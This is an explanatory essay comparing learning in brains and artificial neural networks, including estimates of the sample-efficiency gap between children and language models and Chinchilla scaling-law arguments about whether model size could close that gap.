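# Biological and machine learning compared: whether evolution found learning algorithms that AI still lacks

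## Learning in brains and in neural networks: the basic parts

Biological learning is a lasting change in an animal's behaviour that comes from its experience. Machine learning is the adjustment of a computer program's internal numbers to fit data. Researchers compare the two partly because the basic design of artificial neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence (AI), comes from the brain, and partly because the two kinds of learning seem to require very different amounts of data. People often pick up a new skill from a few examples or a sentence of instruction, while a neural network that starts from nothing may need thousands or millions of examples. A learner's sample efficiency is how little data it needs to reach a stated level of performance, given what it knew at the start.

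Some researchers infer that evolution found learning algorithms that AI has not replicated. Others attribute the difference to animals' inherited knowledge, brain size, richer experience, or an unfair comparison. Judging between these explanations requires some terms from both fields, and one example can introduce most of them. A child and a language model each encounter a card game that is new to them. Players must follow the first player's suit, and the highest card of that suit wins the round, but any seven beats everything else.

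### Weights, loss and gradient descent

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. A unit multiplies each signal it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and passes on a result. Engineers usually arrange the units in layers. The first layer takes in numbers that describe the situation (here, the cards in a player's hand and on the table), and the last layer puts out an answer, such as a probability for each card that the player might put down next. According to *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), a modern generative model has between a billion and a trillion adjustable values, called parameters. Nearly all of them are weights.

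The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. Training needs a measure of how bad they are, called the loss. For a network that makes predictions, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose a good player in the training records played the seven of clubs, and the network gave that card a probability of 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. It would have been about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and zero at a probability of 1.

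Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For every weight there is a number that expresses how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and the full list of these numbers is the gradient. Each weight then moves a little way in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient. The learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the gradient for one weight is 2 and η is 0.001, that weight goes down by 0.002. The training program repeats this step on batch after batch of examples.

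Backpropagation computes the gradient for every weight in one backward sweep. Working it out one weight at a time would mean running the whole network again for each of perhaps a trillion weights. The sweep starts from the error at the output and goes back through the layers, giving each unit an error term for how its activity should change to improve the answer. The change to a weight is then the activity of the unit at the sending end multiplied by the error term of the unit at the receiving end (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019, *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*). This is a solution to credit assignment, the problem of working out which connections or earlier actions caused a good or bad result. A poor guess in the card game might come from weights that confuse clubs with spades, or from weights that treat a seven as a low card, and backpropagation corrects each weight according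 to its contribution to the error.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is trained in stages. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives an unusually full record of these stages for six open models, the largest with about 375 billion parameters.

Pretraining is the longest stage. The team trained the large model to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. This data needs no human labels, because the next token is the right answer. Pretraining took most of the computation and gave the model most of its knowledge. The team then trained the model with the same objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with much longer documents. Developers call this second step mid-training, and according to *Priming Base Models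 for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), it is now generally part of training frontier models.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a reward replaces the known right answer. The team trained five versions of the model, each in one domain, such as search or scientific reasoning. Each version attempted tasks, an automatic verifier scored the outcomes, and the training program adjusted the weights to make successful attempts more likely. For the card game, a verifier would only need to check who won. The team then merged the five versions into one and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is more prediction training on demonstrations of the wanted behaviour. The order can vary, and Amo Alonso and Pavone describe fine-tuning as the step before reinforcement learning.

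After that the weights normally stay fixed, but a model can still adapt to a new task from material in its current input, which is called in-context learning. A user can paste in the rules of the card game with a few sample rounds, and the model can play accordingly. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, overlook this when they write that AI models, once deployed, learn "essentially nothing", though they are right about the weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made in-context learning famous with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters. They typically gave it 10 to 100 worked examples of a task without changing its weights, and found that on some tasks it came close to networks that others had fine-tuned for the purpose. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, while the K2 Team trained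 its large model on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, enough for a rulebook and a long record of play.

In-context learning lasts only as long as the material stays in the input. In a new conversation, the model treats the seven as an ordinary card unless someone supplies the rules again. In-weight learning persists because it changes the weights. It is also unclear how much of in-context learning is new, since Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a task from scratch this way or recognises one from its training data. The doubt is serious for a game so much like whist.

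### Neurons, synapses and plasticity

The brain's counterpart of a unit is the neuron, a cell that receives signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when those signals add up to enough. The spike travels to the cell's synapses, its junctions with other neurons, where it typically releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. The strength of a synapse is roughly equivalent to a weight. The human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> synapses (Zador, 2019, *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*).

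Much of human thought depends on the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Neuroscientists have long speculated that its main part, the neocortex, consists of many copies of one small circuit, and the areas for sight and hearing do look quite similar in their wiring. If the speculation is right, the child uses much the same kind of circuit to read the cards and to follow the spoken rules.

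Synaptic plasticity is the strengthening or weakening of synapses as a result of activity. Its best-studied form is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in a synapse's strength, which Bliss and Lømo described in rabbits in 1973. *Long-term potentiation* (Abraham, Bliss and colleagues, 2024) reviews the fifty years of work since then, including evidence that the effect can last at least a year in rats. In some experiments, a synapse tends to strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and to weaken when it fires just after. There is good evidence that memory depends on such changes, though it comes mostly from rodents. In one study in the review, mice were trained to stay on a rotating rod. Connections between the neurons active during learning became denser in two linked motor areas, but only in the mice that mastered the task.

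Such a timing rule uses only the activity of two connected cells, so by itself it contains no information about whether the child won the round. How the brain determines which synapses to change after a lost round is an open problem, as *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* acknowledges, and the candidate answers need their own section. A plainer difference is that the brain has no separate training phase. *Grand Challenge at the Frontiers of Synaptic Neuroscience* points out that storing information and using it are not separate modes in a brain. The child learns the game while playing it, and may well remember it next week.

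### Evolution and lifetime, engineers and training runs

"Learning" means different things in the two fields. In neuroscience it means change through an individual's experience, which excludes the wiring of the retina because genes direct it without experience. In AI it covers nearly everything that ends up in a network's weights. Zador addresses this mismatch by describing two nested searches. The outer search is evolution, which runs over generations and has the number of offspring as its measure of success. The inner search is the learning that one animal does in its lifetime. Evolution shapes the brain only through the genome, which is far too small to list every connection and so has to contain rules for growing them.

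No ancestor of the child played this card game, so evolution cannot have given the child the rules. It could have given the child good eyesight, an interest in what other people are doing, and the ability to remember a rule after hearing it once.

In AI, the inner loop is the training run and the outer loop is mostly people. Dupoux and colleagues describe it as ordinary research, in which scientists and engineers try designs, publish them and keep the ones that work. The K2 Team's report gives a small-scale example. Before the main training run, the team fitted a rule for learning rates across models of several sizes and chose its data mixture by predicting how each candidate would score at full scale. Small trials matter because, as Dupoux and colleagues note, a whole lifetime of learning gives the outer loop only one data point. Evolution could work this way because it had so many lifetimes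 to draw on, by Zador's estimate quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years.

Pretraining is hard to match to either evolution or an animal's learning, because a network that starts from random weights has to get from its data both what an animal inherits and what it learns. Zador suggests, half seriously, that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for supervised learning (training on examples with known answers). Brown and colleagues likewise treat pretraining as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner one. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) instead adopts a three-level scheme from Wang, in which evolution shapes learning across many tasks, and that learning shapes how each particular task is learned.

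How the child and the model compare at learning a card game depends on whether pretraining is treated as the model's lifetime or its evolution. If it is the model's lifetime, the model processed trillions of tokens before its first card game, while the child needed only a few years of talk and play. If it is the model's evolution, the child's first evening of playing should be compared with the page of rules in the model's input. Neither analogy fits well. Pretraining sets every weight directly, which evolution cannot do for a human brain, and it uses a record of human culture that evolution never had.

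### Where evolution could have stored an advantage

An outer loop can improve a learner in several places, and engineers make some choice, good or bad, about each of them.

| Place | In a brain | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Size and architecture | Number of neurons; the regions and the routes between them | Number of parameters; the layers and how they connect |
| Initial wiring | Circuits that work at or soon after birth | Starting weights, usually random |
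| Learning rule | How activity and its results change a synapse | Gradient descent with backpropagation |
| Training signals | Hunger, pain, curiosity, the pull of faces and voices | Prediction loss, then rewards from verifiers or human ratings |
| Memory systems | Fast storage of single events alongside slow learning of skills | The current input, alongside the weights |
| Ways of gathering experience | Looking, handling, asking, playing | Data that engineers collect and filter; attempts at set tasks |

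Only some of these would count as a better learning algorithm. Good initial wiring could give an animal a head start without changing how fast it learns. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case in artificial networks. A small network of about 2,000 parameters served as a "genome" that generated the starting weights of a network 300 times its size. The larger network could identify 94% of handwritten digits before any training of its own, against about 98% for a fully trained one. When given pictures of clothing instead, it learned somewhat more slowly than a network with random starting weights. In a test with colour photographs, the inherited weights again gave a higher starting point but did not change the pace of learning. The early layers of the photograph network did help with another task, reading house numbers,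 so inherited structure can sometimes speed up later learning.

Researchers who agree that evolution stored something valuable disagree about where. Zador points to the brain's wiring, and argues that most animal behaviour owes little to clever learning. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), Marblestone, Wayne and Kording proposed that the brain trains its different areas on many different signals, which change as the animal develops, within an architecture suited to the problems it faces. Marblestone later argued in the magazine Asterisk that AI had substantially mastered architectures and learning rules, and that the training signals remained to be explored. Dupoux and colleagues put more weight on the last row of the table. A toddler with a new toy can experiment with it, watch another child or listen to an adult, and switches between these unprompted, whereas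 a model's developers set the sequence in advance.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Ordinary deployed AI models have fixed weights, while brains keep changing their connections. This difference is partly a choice about deployment, because gradient descent can continue after a model is released. It is harder to tell whether the brain uses a learning rule that no AI system has, because nobody knows what the brain's rule is.

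Another question is whether the brain's way is better, and the answer can differ for data, computation and energy. If the child plays well after twenty rounds and a program needs a million simulated ones, the child has learned from less data. The program may still finish learning sooner, and its use of computation and energy would have to be measured separately. Even the comparison of data depends on whether the experience of the child's ancestors counts.

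It is unclear whether general intelligence, roughly the ability to do the whole range of things people can do, requires the brain's way of learning. Zador accepts the comparison with aeroplanes, which fly without flapping, but points out that an aeroplane cannot dive into water to catch a fish. He argues that what people call general intelligence is so closely fitted to human abilities that only a machine built much like a brain could match it. That argument was easier to make in 2019. Language models with little resemblance to a cortex now do software engineering and long research tasks, so at least part of the human range does not require a brain-like design. Marblestone reports in Asterisk that many AI researchers think a sufficiently large model might hold enough knowledge to make further learning unnecessary. This is plausible for card games, because most new ones resemble old ones,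 but much less obvious for a job or a science that the training data does not cover.

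## Sample efficiency: what it means and how large the gap is

Neural networks need from about a thousand to a million times more data than people, according to published estimates. By another way of counting, a four-year-old has taken in more data than a large language model. The estimates differ mainly because they are based on different definitions of data and of what counts as having learned.

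### Criterion, prior and unit

A learner's sample efficiency depends on the smallest amount of data it needs to meet a given criterion, starting from a given prior. The less data it needs, the more sample-efficient it is. The gap between two learners is the ratio of these amounts, which is meaningful only if both learners must meet the same criterion and their data are measured in the same unit. Their priors can differ, but the comparison has to state them. Otherwise, a learner that started out knowing most of the answer will appear to learn quickly.

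In the card game where sevens beat everything, sample efficiency might be measured by how many rounds a player needs before winning as often as an experienced player. A whist player might need five rounds, and someone who has never played cards might need fifty. The whist player's earlier experience could explain this gap, so it wouldn't show that the two have different learning algorithms.

Similarly, a post on the forum LessWrong points out that a single network architecture can look hopelessly inefficient when it starts from random weights and very efficient when it adapts from a strong base. There is also a theoretical reason to state what a learner starts with. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, Yann LeCun cites the "no free lunch" theorems, by which any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. Sample efficiency is therefore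 always relative to some set of tasks, and people designed most of the tasks in these comparisons for people.

Whether humans or language models appear more sample-efficient can depend on the criterion. According to the LessWrong post, language models were already better than humans at predicting the next token by 2022. A human would need an impossible amount of data to match them on that task.

It is also hard to decide what to count, because some learners practise on experience they generate themselves. AlphaZero, a program for board games, learned from 40 million games against itself. Byrnes would count all 40 million, though he imagines someone objecting that the program needed only 100 to learn the rules and that the rest might as well have been simulated. A person who replays a game mentally notices little else, so in people replay replaces new experience rather than adding to it. An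 engineer with many computers and little data could reasonably count only the 100.

### What sample efficiency leaves out

Compute efficiency depends on how many arithmetic operations a learner needs to meet the criterion, and energy efficiency depends on how many joules it needs. You can't infer either from the amount of data. According to the estimate in the LessWrong post, AlphaStar, a program that reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and 13,300 years of play against itself. A person can become competitive in well under a year. But AlphaStar's self-play took 44 days, because many copies played at once.

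Robustness is how well a skill still works when conditions change. If the criterion is driving on a dry road, a learner that meets it after ten hours of practice is sample-efficient, even if it fails the first time it drives in snow.

Breadth of knowledge is the easiest of these to confuse with sample efficiency, because all of a language model's abilities come from the same training data. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, calculated that a person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to read 30 trillion tokens, a typical training set. A person needs far less text to become a competent lawyer, but the model's training data also gives it a working knowledge of organic chemistry and forty programming languages, which law school does not teach.

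Total data and marginal data should be considered separately. Suppose a learner takes in an amount N of general data, then an extra amount m for each of k skills. It uses an average of N/k + m data per skill. With enough skills, N/k becomes small, even for a model trained on trillions of tokens. The marginal data for one more skill, m, does not shrink as k grows, and it is the better guide to how quickly a learner will adapt to a new job.

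In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI also needs a great deal of data to learn each additional skill. Companies that supply training data recruit specialists for tasks as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. By Patel's account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example solutions, marking criteria and explanations of their reasoning, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times.

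The argument is strong against in-weight learning but much weaker against in-context learning. As the LessWrong post notes, a frontier model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading the documentation once. This takes very little marginal data, though the model does not keep the skill as a programmer would. Spending on experts is also an imperfect measure of m because it reflects how much data companies find worth buying, and a company that sells to millions of users may want far more reliability than an employer expects from a new hire.

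### Counting words

In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel assumes that a person hears or reads an average of 2,000 words an hour. This comes to 200 million words over 100,000 waking hours, or 18 years at about 15 hours a day. Patel compares it with training sets of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold". The ratio is 50,000 for 10 trillion tokens, 500,000 for 100 trillion, and a million for 200 trillion. The largest training set among the open models listed in the LessWrong post has 40 trillion tokens, a ratio of 200,000.

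People also differ a lot in how much language they encounter. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough bounds. At the upper end, a child hears about a million words a month, and a 20-year-old who has also read two or three books a week for years may have encountered 400 million. At the lower end, where adults talk little to children, a child hears about 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million by age 20 without much reading. The table compares these amounts with three sizes of training set.

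| Words a person has met by about 20 | 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million (little talk, little reading) | 330,000 | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| 200 million (Patel's average) | 50,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| 400 million (heavy reader) | 25,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 |

So "a million fold" is fair for someone who grew up with little language, but too high for the average person. These ratios should all be about a third lower, because a token is shorter than a word. LeCun counts 30 trillion tokens as 20 trillion words. Frank's own estimate was smaller, three to five orders of magnitude, largely because the models in the comparison had trained on a trillion tokens or fewer. The gap in this sense has grown since 2023 because newer models train on more text, not because people learn more efficiently.

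That growth is a reason for caution, because these figures are the amounts of data developers used, while n is the amount a learner needs. According to the LessWrong post, training on the same text for up to four passes lowers a model's loss nearly as much as using fresh text for each pass, but developers have usually found it more economical to add fresh text. Nobody set out to find the smallest corpus from which a frontier model could learn. Larger models also need somewhat less data to reach the same loss. Training models on child-sized corpora gives a more direct test of n.

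Frank adds that researchers usually test language models on complex reasoning, and children on simple tasks with plenty of help. Frank still expected a gap under matched tests. Adults can pass most of the tests set for language models, although no adult has read a trillion words. Even a child at the lower bound can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

### Counting everything a child sees

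Words are a very small part of what reaches a child's brain. The best-known attempt to count the rest is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, an interview from March 2024. LeCun put the traffic in the optic nerves at about 20 megabytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so the total is

20 × 10<sup>6</sup> bytes/s × 16,000 h × 3,600 s/h ≈ 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes

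A training set of 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, at two bytes each, is 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. By these figures, the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the model. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world.

The 20 megabytes is the doubtful number, because it assumes 10 bytes a second for each of about two million nerve fibres. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006) had estimated the information rate per cell in guinea pigs. The researchers showed films of natural motion to pieces of retina and recorded the spikes of single ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. They ran each film 60 to 100 times. A cell's response varies even when the film is identical, and that variation carries no information about the film, so they subtracted it from the total variation. This left 6 to 13 bits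 a second, depending on the type of cell. A human eye with a million such cells would send roughly 10 million bits a second. This estimate treats every cell as an independent channel, although neighbouring cells carry some of the same information.

Ten bits is an eighth of the 10 bytes in the original estimate. In the April 2026 lecture, LeCun used one byte per fibre, which is close to the measured value, and a larger training set of 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each. These figures give the child 1.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes and the model 0.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>. LeCun still concludes that the four-year-old has seen more data, but the ratio has fallen from more than 50 to about 1.2.

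The LessWrong post makes a similar correction for a 12-year-old. It allows 10 bits a second for each fibre, adds only 20% for the second eye because both eyes see much the same scene, and assumes 200 million waking seconds. This gives 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. The text corpus is 40 trillion tokens, at an estimated 4 bits each after ideal compression, or 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. The child's visual input is then about 15 times the text corpus. If each token is counted at its storage size of 16 bits, the ratio is only about 4. The figure of 15 also overstates the child's relative input, because it removes redundancy from the text but not from the visual input, which includes long stretches of looking at the same wall.

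The result depends even more on where along the visual pathway the bits are counted. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that a widely quoted figure of about a billion bits a second applies to the light-sensitive cones of one eye, before the retina compresses the signal. *The restless brain* gives a figure of about 10,000 bits a second reaching the input layer of the visual cortex, at the far end of the pathway.

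| Where the count is made | Bits per second | Total by age 12, relative to 40 trillion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 2,000 times as much |
| Optic nerves | 1.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 15 times as much |
| Input layer of visual cortex | 10<sup>4</sup> | one eightieth as much |

Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through all the senses from birth to adulthood. That is roughly 30 to 300 tokens per waking second, far less detail than the optic nerve carries. By this estimate, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens gets at least a hundred times more data than the person. No single one of these counts is correct, because a learner can only use the part of the stream that bears on what it is learning, and nobody has measured that part.

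It is also unfair to count the child's vision but only the model's text, as Byrnes points out, because frontier models train on images too. Some train mostly on video. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group built to predict what happens in videos, trained on a million images and a million hours of video, over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake.

### People who see or hear nothing

Byrnes observes that people born blind are just as competent as anyone else except at tasks that need sight, and says the same of deafblind people. This suggests that the volume of visual data doesn't explain why people learn quickly. He estimates from memory that vision makes up more than 99% of sensory data. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reproduces figures from the 1980s that give touch a larger share: 10<sup>7</sup> bits a second for vision, 10<sup>6</sup>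 for touch and 10<sup>5</sup> for hearing. A blind child would receive about a tenth of the usual input on the older figures, and less than a hundredth on Byrnes's. By the age of 12, the total would be between a seventh and one and a half times the size of the 40-trillion-token corpus, so blind children learn without the large sensory advantage in LeCun's first estimate.

Blind people even learn a good deal about how things look. In research that Xie and Alanwar review, people born blind largely agreed with sighted people about the shape, texture and size of animals. The two groups differed most on colour, but the blind people understood just as well why objects have the colours they do. They must have learned much of this through language.

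Patel argues, without attempting a count, that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent. Signing activates the same language areas of the brain that speech does in hearing people, so whether language is signed or spoken seems to matter little. But too little language does do harm. Xie and Alanwar describe deaf adults in Nicaragua who, as children, had acquired only the early form of a sign language that was still developing. These adults did worse on tests of understanding that another person can hold a false belief.

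The claim about deafblind people is less well supported, since Byrnes cites no studies, and the age at which someone lost sight and hearing would make a large difference. Even so, the blind and deaf cases rule out the simplest version of the sensory explanation, that people learn fast because they take in so many bits. They do not rule out LeCun's broader view that intelligence needs some contact with a reality outside language, since a blind child still handles objects, moves around a room and finds out what happens when something drops. LeCun accepted in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that this reality could be simulated.

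### Learning to drive, and learning to drive a robot

A teenager can learn to drive with 20 to 30 hours of practice, or 600 to 900 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's taxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. Waymo's total is at least 300,000 times the teenager's, and Tesla's is more than 10 million times the teenager's.

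These ratios do not measure sample efficiency, because the mileage totals count distance driven rather than training data. Waymo's cars covered those miles after they were good enough to drive alone, and the system may have needed more or less training than that. (Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.) Tesla's total is the distance its customers drove, which may not all have been used for training.

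A newly licensed 17-year-old also meets a much lower safety standard than Waymo's cars. In an earlier analysis of 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Serious crashes are rare, and the last improvements in safety depend on handling rare situations that most people never meet in their first year of driving, or at all.

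The teenager also starts with a prior, having spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Patel includes this experience and still puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude or more. Sixteen years is about 90,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles come to 330 million hours, nearly 4,000 times as many, which is consistent with Patel's figure. Waymo's road miles come to 9 million hours, only about 100 times as many.

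Teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot from a distance, would make a cleaner comparison. The person and the AI control the same machine and can use the same cameras, so a difference in bodies cannot explain a difference in results. In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel asserts that a person can learn to operate almost any humanoid or robot arm within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended work. He offers no data on how fast operators learn. Even if he is right, the operator has used hands since infancy and already knows what a cup is, so those hours include only the training added to extensive prior knowledge.

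### Holding the experience constant

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with a fleet's lifetime mileage. He proposes a test in which any existing general-purpose learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. If it drove as well as a person after that, the teenager's advantage would have come from earlier experience.

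Nobody has run this experiment. Byrnes infers the result from the behaviour of companies. He argues that if such an algorithm existed, someone would have used it, since it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He concludes that the brain can do something that no existing algorithm can, even with the same data.

The LessWrong post's reply is that a suitable model might be too large for a car. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. If each of the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses is worth one parameter, which is very uncertain, the teenager's brain is more than 4,000 times the size of the largest network the computer could hold at that precision. A company limited to that memory cannot use a network as large as the brain, so it has good reason to make up for a small network with an enormous amount of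 driving data.

A car's memory limits what a company can sell, but this explains Tesla's choices better than it answers Byrnes, because an experimenter could run a much larger model in a data centre and have it drive a simulated car. The cost of training such a large model on 18 years of video is a more serious obstacle, and it makes the fact that no company has tried weaker evidence. Byrnes anticipated both replies and rejects them.

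The post's author also concedes that some algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for learning a model of the world that carries over to new situations. He gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That experiment differs from the teenager's case, because two years of driving is 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times the teenager's practice, although it is much less than the 18 years of experience that came before that practice.

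Byrnes's version equalises what the two learners experience, but not what they start with. The teenager starts with a brain that evolution shaped, and the algorithm starts with whatever its designers gave it. If the algorithm failed, the reason could be how it learns or what it started with.

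## How much of the gap larger models and more computation could close

The simplest explanation for people's advantage is that they learn with a much bigger network. A human brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data, Patel puts current frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 to 30 times as large. Larger language models do learn more from each token of text. Size was also a good way for evolution to improve learning, because an animal can't lengthen its childhood indefinitely to collect more data but can feed a bigger brain. Engineers, by contrast, have mostly had plenty of text and not enough computation.

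### The Chinchilla law

A scaling law gives a way to work out what size is worth. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the basic observation: as models, data and computation grow, the training loss falls along a power law, which looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the losses:

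L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The term A/N<sup>a</sup> is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D<sup>b</sup> is the extra loss from too little data. The group tested its conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio became a rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation.

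The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, recovered much of the data from the published plots and found that the fitted formula matched it poorly. It also disagreed with the 20-to-1 rule that the same authors had used. Their own fit, which agrees with the rule, is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/D<sup>0.3658</sup>

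### What an infinitely large model would save

Patel uses the law to argue that size cannot explain the human advantage. Patel starts with a compute-optimal model, one whose developers split their computation between parameters and data to get the lowest loss, and asks how much less data an infinitely large model would need to reach the same loss.

Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with fixed computation, a 1% increase in N costs a 1% reduction in D. The larger N lowers the size term by about a per cent of itself, and the smaller D raises the data term by about b per cent of itself. At the best split, these two changes cancel:

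a · A/N<sup>a</sup> = b · B/D<sup>b</sup>

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) · B/D<sup>b</sup>. Now let N grow without limit. The size term vanishes, and the data term can rise to fill the whole amount. The smaller quantity of data, D′, satisfies

B/D′<sup>b</sup> = (1 + b/a) · B/D<sup>b</sup>

and so

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)<sup>1/b</sup>

The saving is a factor of 8.5 with the original exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, and 7.1 with the corrected ones. This factor doesn't depend on A, B or E, so it applies equally to small and large models. Patel rounds the saving to about 10 and points out that people are thousands to millions of times more efficient than the models.

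By the corrected formula, an infinitely large model trained on 200 million tokens, about as many words as Patel thinks a person meets by adulthood, would have a loss of 3.73. A compute-optimal model reaches the same loss with 1.4 billion tokens and 54 million parameters, less than half as many as the smallest GPT-2 from 2019. This is an extrapolation, because Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on 5 to 500 billion tokens. But if it is even roughly right, a transformer the size of a brain, trained in the usual way on a person's lifetime of words, would be a very poor language model.

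The factor of 7 may not apply to the human advantage as Patel measures it. The factor holds at equal loss in predicting web text, whereas Patel compares general competence, for which nobody has a scaling law.

### Starting from an overtrained model

Patel says that different constants would not change the nature of the result, though it does change a good deal with a different starting point. Developers often train a model that is smaller than the compute-optimal one on far more data, because a small model is cheaper to run for millions of users. Such a model has more to gain from added parameters than a compute-optimal one.

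In a later essay, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) write that frontier models are "up to 100x overtrained". If that means 100 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, such a model has a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data of a compute-optimal model trained with the same computation. Its size term is then 5.4 times its data term, whereas the two are nearly equal in the compute-optimal model. An infinitely large model would need 163 times less data to reach the same loss, or 204 times less with the original constants.

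The table gives the savings at equal loss for finite increases in size too, all from the corrected formula.

| Size relative to the starting model | Data saving, compute-optimal start | Data saving, start overtrained by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 | 44 |
| 20 times | 4.1 | 62 |
| 100 times | 5.3 | 98 |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 | 131 |
| Infinite | 7.1 | 163 |

Under the second assumption, a network only 20 times as large could give a 62-fold saving. That is substantial, though much of it comes from reversing a choice developers made to save money.

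The higher figures are also hard to reconcile with Patel's estimate of model size. Training a five-trillion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens gives 20 tokens per parameter, which isn't overtraining. The K2 Team's largest open model used 40 tokens per parameter. The claim of 100-fold overtraining makes sense mainly for models that use a small fraction of their parameters on any one token, if the ratio counts only the parameters in use. But then the size comparison with the brain should use that smaller count too. It is safest to treat 7 and 163 as the ends of a range.

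Larger models could reduce a person's 200,000-fold advantage over a model trained on 40 trillion tokens to between 1,200-fold and 28,000-fold. A reduction to 1,200-fold would close two of the gap's five orders of magnitude, so Patel's derivation does not show that size is unimportant.

The formula may be unreliable at a ratio of data to parameters as extreme as the brain's. It adds the extra loss from having too few parameters to the extra loss from having too little data, which assumes that the two shortages don't interact. That assumption becomes more doubtful as the ratio of tokens to parameters moves away from 20. The brain gets two words for every million synapses, a ratio 10 million times lower. Even with Patel's guess of up to hundreds of billions of tokens through all the senses, the brain's ratio would be thousands of times below 20.

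### Synapses and parameters

The assumption that a synapse is worth one parameter could be wrong in either direction. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one large cell from a rat's cortex. They needed five to eight layers to reproduce its spikes with millisecond precision. Much of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, which makes a cell's response to several nearby inputs very different from the sum of its responses to each. When the simulation left this receptor out, one hidden layer was enough. If each neuron is equivalent to a deep network, counting one parameter per synapse could badly understate how many parameters a model would need to match the brain.

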